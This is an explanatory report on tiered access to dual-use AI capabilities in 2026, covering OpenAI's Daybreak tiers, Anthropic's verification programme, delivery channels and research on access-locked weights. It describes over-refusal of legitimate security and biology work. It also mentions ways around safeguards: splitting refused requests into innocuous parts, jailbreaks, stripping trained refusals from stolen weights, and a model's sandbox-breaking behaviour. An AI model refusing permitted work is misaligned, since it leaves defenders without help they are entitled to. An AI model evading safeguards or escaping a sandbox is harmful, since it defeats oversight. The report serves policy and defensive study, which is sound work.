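# Tiered access to powerful AI capabilities by delivery channel and user trust

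## What tiered access is and how it came into use

Tiered access means that an AI developer gives different users different versions of the same capability. The version a user gets may depend on who they are, where they are, which product or cloud service they use, and whether they may share the access with others. Most working examples date from 2026 and concern cybersecurity. AI models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and people who fix software need much the same help from them as attackers do.

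OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows the answers that different users would get to the same prompts. The first prompt asks for a proof of concept, a small working program that demonstrates how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The flaw was already public and affected React Server Components, software for building websites. An ordinary user of GPT‑5.5, then OpenAI's strongest general model, would get either a notice about possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. A user whom OpenAI had approved as a defender would get the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and written instructions.

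An engineer who has just installed a patch may ask a model for an exploit to check that it no longer works. An attacker may send the same request because many sites have not installed the patch. The wording doesn't show which of them should get an answer, and either could claim to own the server. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may be the start of a repair or a break-in. The model cannot check whether the code belongs to the user.

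A *dual-use capability* is one that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus that evades the immune system. A developer who judges requests by their text alone will turn away some legitimate users (over-refusal) and help some dangerous ones (under-refusal). Attackers can make under-refusal worse by splitting a request that any model would refuse into innocuous questions, none of which reveals the purpose.

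Wybitul argues that reading more of the conversation does not help much, because the user wrote it. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its systems and report the weak points. The developer needs hard-to-fake evidence from outside the chat, such as an identity document or a professional certificate.

This argument applies only to the grey zone, because developers refuse plainly malicious requests whoever sends them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars any request with stated malicious intent even for its most trusted users, according to the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*. Evidence about identity is also limited. A passport shows who someone is, and a job on a security team makes an honest purpose more likely, but neither shows what the person will do with an exploit. Approval therefore tends to come in degrees. When the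 prompt in OpenAI's example went on to ask for an attack on a live website, the approved defender got only advice on checking for exposure. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stronger verification, built the attack tool and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate its scheme, so they show how it intended the models to behave but give little evidence of how reliably they do so.

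### Between one policy for everyone and no release

The simplest alternative is a single policy, in which the developer decides how much help with hacking is too much and applies that limit to every user. The developer enforces the limit partly by training the model to refuse, and usually also with a *safeguard classifier*, a separate system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Any change to the limit affects both attackers and defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had conceded in February that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith work.

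A developer can also withhold a model altogether. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Withholding a model keeps it from both attackers and defenders, and the protection lasts only until someone else offers something similar. OpenAI expected other providers to release many capable models soon, some with *open weights*, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters and run or alter the model on their own machines. The developer can't enforce access tiers on such a model because people can use it without going through the developer.

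An *access tier* is a level of permitted capability with its own conditions of entry and use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two tiers of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for those who apply and pass a check. A Fable user who triggers the safeguards still gets a reply, but from a weaker model. For blocked cybersecurity requests, that model is the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

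Approved users often get *reduced refusals*, a setting that blocks fewer of their requests than the public's. The effect depends on which layer of safeguards the developer relaxes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together. The general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the outer classifier safeguards on and 2.0% with them off. A sister model trained to be more permissive completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the general model's refusals of these requests therefore came from its training. The test is OpenAI's own and measures willingness only on the hardest requests, so it does not show how much ordinary defensive work the classifier had been blocking.

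### Who is asking, by what route, and for whose use

Anyone designing a tiered scheme has to settle who is asking, which channel the request comes through, and who is meant to use the answer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers, addresses each question explicitly.

*Vetting* is the developer's check of a user's identity, work and security before granting a tier. AI developers call the identity part know-your-customer, or KYC, a term borrowed from banking. Some schemes also look at *origin*, meaning the country, nationality, ownership or controlling government behind a request. Anthropic lets individuals, such as independent researchers, apply for the lowest of its tiers and keeps the upper two for organisations. A successful applicant receives a *grant*, an approval that ties the tier to a named person, organisation, workspace or account. A company that has two separate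 Anthropic accounts and is approved for one has to apply again for the other.

The *deployment channel* is the route by which users reach a model, which may be the developer's own app or programming interface, a cloud platform, another company's product, or downloaded weights. The developer runs a *first-party channel* itself. On a *third-party platform*, another company passes requests along, and the developer may see little of who sent them or why. The developer sees even less under *zero data retention* (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. ZDR appeals to businesses with confidential code, but it leaves the developer with no record to search for misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's more permissive models might come with limits on ZDR use, particularly through third-party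 platforms. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme, with exemptions for some organisations.

The third matter is whom the work serves. *Internal use* is work on the approved organisation's own code and infrastructure, while *external use* is work for its customers or inside a product they use. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm with access may test its own network but needs a second approval to use the capability for a client. Without such a rule, one vetted company could open the capability to thousands of people the developer never checked. The general problem, *inheritance of access*, is how far access passes from its holder to employees, subsidiaries, customers, products and software agents.

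Strict control on one of these points can make up for looser control on another. Mythos 5.2 is in principle for vetted users, but Help Net Security reports that business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme if they do so through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the fixes. These customers get the model's bug-finding ability in a form that Anthropic has designed for repair work, and the product's limits partly replace vetting.

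### From GPT‑3 to the programmes of 2026

The idea of controlling a model by controlling access to it predates all of these schemes. In June 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT‑3 to outside users only through an API, a programming interface through which other software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI kept the weights, so it could watch for misuse and cut off accounts. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this practice "structured access" and set out a rationale for it. Under structured access, developers allow controlled, arm's-length use of a system instead of distributing it openly, and they prevent users from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get round the limits.

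Two approaches proposed in 2025 put more weight on the user. Wybitul suggested that providers refuse grey-zone requests by default and open each category of knowledge to people with suitable credentials. He described the plan as high-level and untested. Advocates of "differential access" wanted developers to steer cyber capabilities towards defenders, by promoting access for some groups as well as withholding it from others.

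OpenAI also turned to tiered access because of its own test results. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI said in December that it was preparing a trusted access programme for qualifying users and opened it two months later. Others followed quickly. The date for the latest OpenAI entry in the table comes from the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Claude Mythos Preview was public by 14 April, since the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that day that OpenAI's new model looked like an answer to it.

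| Date in 2026 | Developer | What opened | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals; some teams by invitation |
| April, by the 14th | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Defenders taking part in Glasswing |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT‑5.4‑Cyber and additional tiers | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
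| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, limited preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Three tiers in the Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT‑6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Users approved for security or biomedical work |

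OpenAI began with an identity check that reduced friction on models anyone could already use, then added more permissive models for smaller groups. Anthropic first gave its most capable cyber model to defenders through Project Glasswing, then expanded access. In August it extended Mythos 5 through security partners and an enlarged verification programme, according to *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT. The verification programme had a single level of access until the October change, and Anthropic lists only Opus and Sonnet models under it.

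A source told Axios in May that GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026), and one major test put Mythos only narrowly ahead. When two models are that close, each company's vetting gives less protection, because an attacker needs to get past only one company's checks, presumably the laxer ones.

OpenAI's stated aims also do not fully match its practice. In April OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria with more automation over time. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) more cautiously stated that capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. In practice, OpenAI has tended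 to release its newest model first to a group it chose. It did this with GPT‑6 Cyber in November because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI plans to extend access to every Daybreak Red customer.

Over the same months, the top tier moved from offering a more permissive model to offering a more capable one. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, in August, had extra training in finding unknown flaws and building exploits, though the general model still beat it on two of the tests that OpenAI published. By November, GPT‑6 Cyber did better than GPT‑6 Astra, the general model it derives from, on most security tasks, even counting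 only those that Astra had attempted without refusing, according to the company's evaluation as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rates the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one level above the "High" it gave GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Someone who took over an approved account in November would therefore gain a more capable model than the public one, rather than mainly a more permissive one as in May.

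## Choosing which capabilities to restrict and how

A developer can place a restriction in the model itself or in the procedure for getting access to it. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gives the example of a developer who does not want anyone to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would take the knowledge away from every user, or vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Tiered access needs both kinds of control, because vetting achieves little unless the software can treat approved users differently. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described proposals to authorise users for dual-use capabilities as "currently hypothetical" and called for working demonstrations.

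### What the proposals would put behind a check

Wybitul proposes restricting access to specific pieces of knowledge. Experts would break a dangerous project, such as growing a hazardous pathogen, into parts: how to obtain, cultivate and purify the pathogen, and how to run the equipment. For each part, they would estimate how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes, then set a risk level and a matching credential. In his example for pathogen biology, basic facts stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produces it. If the user lacks the required credential, the system would refuse and tell them which one they need. If the classification is uncertain, the system may let the answer through with extra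 logging and review.

Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average over all users, and the burden would fall almost entirely on people who study pathogens. He also admits that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs, and he leaves it to providers and their experts to define the categories. Cybersecurity looks like a hard case for his approach, because dividing topics more finely would not separate an exploit used to test a patch from the same exploit used in an attack.

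Advocates of differential access, also writing in 2025, begin by asking which defenders would do the most good with a capability. They would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage medium-risk ones through vetting and fine-grained controls, and deny the highest-risk ones by default to all but a few. The developer rates the model's cyber abilities, then rates each candidate organisation by how securely it could use them and how much others depend on it. Defenders without access may still benefit. In one sample scheme, a government or developer keeps a powerful model to itself, uses it to simulate state-level attacks on other organisations' systems, and gives them the findings. The advocates offer the framework as a guide to judgement and expect developers to blend the approaches, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about giving the same hospital access to the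 same model.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers two versions of a model, one with a dangerous capability and one without it. The developer could serve the more capable version from a separate, secured endpoint to users who have passed a review, and give everyone else the less capable one. Alternatively, everyone could use the more capable version, with a permission check that runs only when a detector flags a dual-use request. This would give more people the stronger model, since most would never trigger the check. Because the check sits outside the model, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) would not be enough to pass it. But a request disguised well enough to evade the detector would never trigger the check. The proposal sets no error rate for the detector and leaves the choice of which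 capabilities to restrict to threat modelling and cost-benefit analysis.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) sort whole systems into three tiers instead. The first tier is for learning and holds deliberately limited models that people may download and use anonymously. The second is for research and development, and adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. The third holds frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logging. Toh and Jain rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest of these four ratings determines the tier, so a fairly weak model that acts for long periods without supervision could be placed in the third. They want national AI safety institutes or a standards body to assign the tiers.

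Toh and Jain give no cut-off scores, however. Their formula requires only that access not widen as capability, autonomy or stakes rise. Assigning one tier to each system also doesn't match what developers now do. Anthropic lets the public use the model behind Mythos in a guarded form, Fable. Read literally, Toh and Jain's rule would put that model in the third tier and bar the public from using it, even for work unrelated to hacking or pathogens.

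### Relaxing a filter, retraining a model or withholding it

The simplest technical way to give approved accounts more access is to switch off a safeguard classifier for them. The provider checks whether each request carries a grant, and if it does, the same model answers without the classifier screening the request. This needs no new training, can vary by request, and is easy to undo. But the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, which is why switching off the classifier made so little difference in OpenAI's test of advanced attack requests.

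OpenAI also ran that test, its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, on the older GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The requests include bypassing a login and privilege escalation (gaining rights the user doesn't have on a machine). Each model ran at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
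| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders, lifts the outer safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work. One prompt OpenAI published was a request for a macOS tool that gets past Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber began to explain how to do this, while the other three configurations refused. OpenAI did not report how many requests it tested or how it graded them. The gap between 2% and 95% is too wide for these omissions to matter much, but the half-point gain from Blue could be noise, since it would be a single answer in a test of 200 requests.

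Training a more permissive variant, the second means, changes those learned refusals. It costs more because the developer must train, test, serve and eventually retire another model. OpenAI assessed GPT‑5.6‑Cyber separately for dangerous capabilities before launch, and it will remove GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its API in February 2027. A variant also permits the same things for every team that uses it, so a team that needs it only to confirm that a patch works also gets the cookie-decryption tool. The developer can limit what customers do with the variant. For example, the model page for OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* rules out fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends restricting fine-tuning because it could add dual-use capabilities without oversight.

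Withholding, the third means, also costs most users the model's harmless uses, unless the developer offers a guarded version, as Anthropic does with Fable.

Someone who takes over a Blue account gets the general model without its outer classifier but with its trained refusals, while someone who takes over a Red account gets the permissive variant. The developer can end either kind of access by revoking the grant. Stolen weights are worse in every case, because they don't include the classifier, which runs outside the model, and trained refusals are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2‑Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

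### Building the lock into the weights

Separate models, each trained without the sensitive texts, would give stronger protection, since a thief cannot easily extract what a model never learned. But every combination of permissions would then need its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method, GRAM, that approximates several such models in one run. They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. General text updates the shared part of the network. A virology paper passes through the shared part and the virology module together. It always updates the module but updates the shared part only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in its module. Each layer computes

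h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The general module always stays on. Granting virology access means setting one of these switches to 1.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and code, with small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the module for one of these subjects turned off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained without the data, and it was about as resistant to a limited attempt to reteach the subject. The method supported five permission profiles for a fifth of the training compute that separate models would have needed. It also worked better than the alternatives when only half the training texts carried subject labels. In that case, the model's performance on the restricted subjects matched that of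 an unrestricted model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering. This is far from complete removal, though much of what a small model learns about any subject is general language. The separation widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Roland and colleagues' work leaves two gaps that matter for a cyber programme. They did not test how the modules hold up under the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their cybersecurity data also came from research papers, while general code went into the shared part of the model. Switching off the cyber module therefore removed knowledge of the literature, but it might not stop a model that programs well from writing an exploit. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Cybersecurity may be such a case,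 because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program.

GRAM protects a downloadable model only if the developer deletes the sensitive modules first. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) addresses the harder case in which everyone downloads the same complete weights. Its secret key is a list of swaps between components in different layers, affecting about 5% of the parameters. The model works normally without the key, and applying the key rearranges the same weights into a second model that also has the restricted knowledge. The researchers first train both arrangements on public text. They then train on the restricted material only through the keyed arrangement, penalizing any change in the public one.

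A 180-million-parameter model trained this way recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. An attacker who trained the public arrangement on half the biographies recovered none of the others. Incomplete keys recovered almost nothing until more than 90% of the swaps were right. The method can add as little as 5% to pretraining. But the experiments used models far smaller than any worth restricting, with stand-ins such as Spanish for the dangerous capability, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security. The key for their larger model would fit in about 13 kilobytes, so it would be easy to hand out and equally easy to leak. Once public, it would unlock every downloaded copy, and the developer could not revoke it.

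Other researchers build authorisation into how a hosted model handles requests. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a model that is useful only with the right key for a role, such as coding or mathematics. It assumes an attacker who can send any prompt but does not hold the server's secret. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) adds permission labels, which the model compares with the knowledge a query requires. El Feghali and colleagues consider passwords in the prompt weak protection, because earlier experiments recovered password-protected abilities by fine-tuning on a few examples.

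| Means | Smallest unit of control | Main cost | What a stolen login or key opens | What a full copy of the weights opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier off | One request | Little beyond account controls | The general model, with its trained refusals | Everything, once the thief removes the refusals |
| Permissive variant | One model | Extra training, testing and serving | The variant, until revocation | The variant, for good |
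| Withheld model | One model | Harmless uses lost to everyone else | The withheld model, until revocation | The withheld model, for good |
| Modules, as in Roland and colleagues | One subject | Complex changes to training | The subjects switched on for that account | Every subject, unless the developer deleted modules first |
| Keyed weights, as in El Feghali and colleagues | One key | About 5% more pretraining | All that the key protects, for good | The public arrangement only, in the attacks tried so far |

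### What a Daybreak approval changes

OpenAI describes Daybreak as using both relaxed safeguards and separate models, and the mix varies by model. The 30 November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page for Daybreak customers describes the mix as follows.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna, GPT‑6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
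| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the workspace or API organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing approved customers only |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
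| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue is for work such as triaging vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. The table shows that Blue approval gives customers less on the newer models. A Blue customer who moves from GPT‑6 Sol to GPT‑6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards. In August OpenAI presented Blue as access to its frontier general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defenders. By the end of November this was no longer true of Astra unless the customer's organisation also had Red. This affects individuals most, because they can apply for Blue but, with a few exceptions, cannot get Red. An independent researcher with Blue may therefore get fewer refusals on an older model but have the same safeguards as the public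 on the best one.

Daybreak is off by default, even after an organisation is approved. Someone in the organisation has to enable it for particular users or a particular API project, and the user then has to turn it on for the request itself. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user does this with a toggle, which is also off by default. In the API, the programmer names the tier in a field. Naming Red does not select a Cyber model, which the programmer must request separately.

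These steps follow an old rule of computer security, least privilege, which gives a task only the permissions it needs. A security engineer who asks the model to summarise a meeting therefore does so under standard safeguards. The steps also cause confusion, because an approved customer who misses one gets the same refusals as before. OpenAI's help page explains what to check when that happens. Anthropic likewise requires an administrator to assign access on most of its products, but access turns on automatically on its individual and Team plans.

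### What Anthropic's three tiers permit

Anthropic divides its programme by technique. Defense Access covers security operations, incident response, malware analysis, and vulnerability triage and validation. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, and developing exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most such operators to use Defense Access.

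All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A higher tier changes only the safeguards, whereas Daybreak Red also gives access to models that Blue customers cannot use. Anthropic's arrangement helps small security teams by giving even the lowest tier the strongest model, but it relies entirely on the safeguards to separate the tiers. Anthropic has not published completion rates like OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tiers differ in practice.

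No access level permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with stated malicious intent. These limits are hardest to maintain in Specialized Access, because a tester who shows that an attacker could take control of a power grid has done almost all the work needed to damage it, and the ban on physical damage applies only to the last step. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may block approved users from doing permitted work while it refines them.

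### Why biology has its own gate

Anthropic's programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks Claude about a dangerous virus faces the same restrictions as everyone else. This is sensible because the evidence used to approve cyber access, such as credit for finding a software flaw, doesn't establish whether a person has a suitable laboratory, biosafety training or a need for virology information.

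The balance between attack and defence also differs between cybersecurity and biology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes biology as a field where defence is especially difficult, harm can spread by contagion, and the barrier to entry is fairly low. Defenders can use an exploit to test whether a software repair has worked, often within minutes, but vaccine developers get no comparably quick benefit from instructions for a more dangerous pathogen.

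OpenAI's biology programmes have a similar structure to Daybreak, with relaxed safeguards on general models and a specialised model above them. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything associated with weapons. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations OpenAI's general models for work such as vaccine development, genomics and public health. *Request access* describes the specialised model, GPT‑Rosalind, as the company's most capable model for life-sciences research, available only to eligible institutions.

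The conditions for biology access are narrower than those in cybersecurity. All three routes are open only to organisations, whereas an individual bug hunter can get Daybreak Blue. The general-model programme also limits customers to the research described in their approved applications, while a cyber tier permits a class of techniques on any system the user is authorised to test. When OpenAI launched its life-sciences models in April, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants had to be working to improve human health and have strong security and governance controls.

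OpenAI also promotes access for some biological defenders, much as advocates of differential access recommended for cybersecurity. In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors vetted outside developers to build tools for pandemic preparedness with GPT‑Rosalind (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the program is needed because those who prevent and detect biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats.

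Anthropic's first restriction was much blunter. In August, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. By then, the company had rewritten its biology classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier on them. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that a safety margin still blocked some low-risk questions. Better rules could reduce mistakes at the edge of the restricted area, but they could not help virologists whose ordinary work fell inside it. Anthropic promised trusted access for such work, and in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Mythos 5.1 for the company's trusted access programmes, with safeguards suited to both cybersecurity and the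 life sciences.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) had proposed much the same for virologists who pass verification, with revocation for anyone who tries to bypass the safeguards. More than 100 other scientists want to act earlier and have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems, Axios reported. Such controls would also limit open-weight models, which vetting schemes cannot cover, but they could deprive legitimate researchers of a model trained on the material. The virology module that Roland and colleagues built suggests a possible compromise, in which a developer trains a module on the sensitive data and enables it only for vetted institutions. The developer would still have to hold the data and keep the complete weights secure.

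## Rating the channels through which a model is delivered

A classifier or a grant check works only on requests that pass through it. Suppose a security analyst asks Claude Mythos 5.2 to write an exploit. If she uses Anthropic's own API, Anthropic can look up her company's grant, run its classifiers, keep a copy of the exchange and have a reviewer read it if a classifier flags it. If she uses the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, Amazon keeps the copy, and Anthropic's reviewers cannot follow up a flag. If she buys access from an unauthorised reseller, Anthropic sees only the reseller's account. The exploit could do the same damage in each case, but Anthropic is less likely to prevent it or find out who was responsible if the request comes through Bedrock or a reseller.

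### Five questions about a channel

Delivery channels differ mainly in whether the developer knows who the end user is, whether it can see the prompts and answers, whether its classifiers run on them, whether a person can review flagged requests, and whether the developer can withdraw access.

A developer cannot match an access tier to a user it cannot identify. Stored content helps it find misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, which a classifier reading one request at a time would miss. Human reviewers separate attacks from false alarms. Withdrawing access limits the damage when the other checks fail.

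The table below is this report's own construction. It rates what each route normally allows a developer to do.

| Channel | Knows the end user? | Sees the content? | Runs its classifiers? | Can a person review a flag? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Yes, as an account holder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each account |
| Developer's API | The customer, but not the customer's own users | Yes, unless the customer has zero data retention | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, for the customer |
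| Cloud service the developer operates | The customer's cloud account | As for the API | Yes | As for the API | Yes, for the cloud account |
| Cloud service the cloud company operates | Only customers who link their account to the developer | Only if the customer agrees to share it | Yes, though the cloud company may operate them | Depends on the cloud company | Yes, through the cloud company |
| Another company's product | The company, and any user who links an account | What the company passes on | Yes | Yes, but the company may hold the user's details | Yes, for the company or a linked user |
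| Unauthorised reseller | No, only the account behind the resale | Yes, with many buyers mixed together | Yes, if the request reaches the real model | The text, but not who wrote it | Only for the reseller's account |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | No | No | No |

A customer's contract can matter as much as the delivery channel. A bank that uses the developer's API with zero data retention may be harder to monitor than a cloud company's customer who has agreed to share data.

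The two kinds of cloud service are easy to confuse because the same cloud company may offer both. Amazon's customers can use Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data, or through Bedrock, where Amazon does, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Google Cloud has the same split between an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed service. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data. Knowing only that a customer uses Claude on Amazon therefore isn't enough to fill in any of the table's middle columns.

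### Anthropic's rules, route by route

Anthropic, for example, turned such differences into rules in its Cyber Verification Program. The version of 2 December 2026 matched the program's three tiers to channels as follows.

| Route to Claude | Tiers available | Condition tied to the route |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra plans | Defense | Covers one individual |
| Team plan | Defense | Applies to every user on the plan |
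| Enterprise plan | All | An administrator assigns access by role |
| Anthropic's API | All | An administrator assigns access by workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | All | The customer links its cloud account first |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform (run by Google) | All | The customer also turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock (run by Amazon) | All, but for few customers | For now, only organisations with a data retention exemption |
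| Third-party platforms | Defense and Red Team | The user links an account through the platform |

Even Anthropic's own products differ in whether a company can limit a grant to some of its staff. The Team plan does not allow this, so a higher tier there would give attack tools to everyone in the company. This may be why Anthropic offers the upper tiers only on the Enterprise plan and the API, where an administrator can choose who gets them.

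People who use Claude through a third-party platform, such as a coding tool, can go through Anthropic's vetting. The platform supplies an enrolment link, the user signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal with it, and Anthropic attaches the grant to the user's profile on the platform. The links expire quickly and work only on platforms that support the programme. In October Anthropic said explicitly that Specialized Access, the tier for attacks on power grids and similar systems, was not available this way. Linking lets Anthropic identify the user, but the user still reaches the model through another company's software, which can add its own instructions and tools. An exploit for a power grid could also leak from that company's servers.

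On the Google-run service, Anthropic asks the customer to let it see the content. The customer links a Google Cloud project to the Verification Portal, turns on the tier, and accepts the Advanced AI Safety Addendum. The customer must then switch on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location, such as the United States or the European Union. Anthropic can then see much the same content as it can on its own API. But the customer may have chosen Google's version to keep its data with a supplier it already trusted, and sharing the data with Anthropic removes that advantage.

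Bedrock has no equivalent arrangement yet. By default, the programme requires that a person be able to review automated safety flags, which Bedrock does not support. Anthropic therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data retention rules. Because Anthropic has already excused these organisations from data retention, the missing review function removes no further safeguard. For other customers, that function is a condition of access. An ordinary Bedrock customer can ask Anthropic for an exemption or use Claude Platform on AWS, where all three tiers are available.

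OpenAI also offers less on Bedrock, although it divides access by model. It lists Bedrock names for GPT‑5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber under Daybreak Red. Customers approved for the stronger GPT‑6 Cyber use it through two first-party channels, Codex and OpenAI's Responses API. Safeguards can also depend on which OpenAI interface a customer uses. Requests to GPT‑6.1 Terra through Chat Completions always get standard safeguards, even if the customer holds a grant.

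### Why Anthropic began to keep prompts for 30 days

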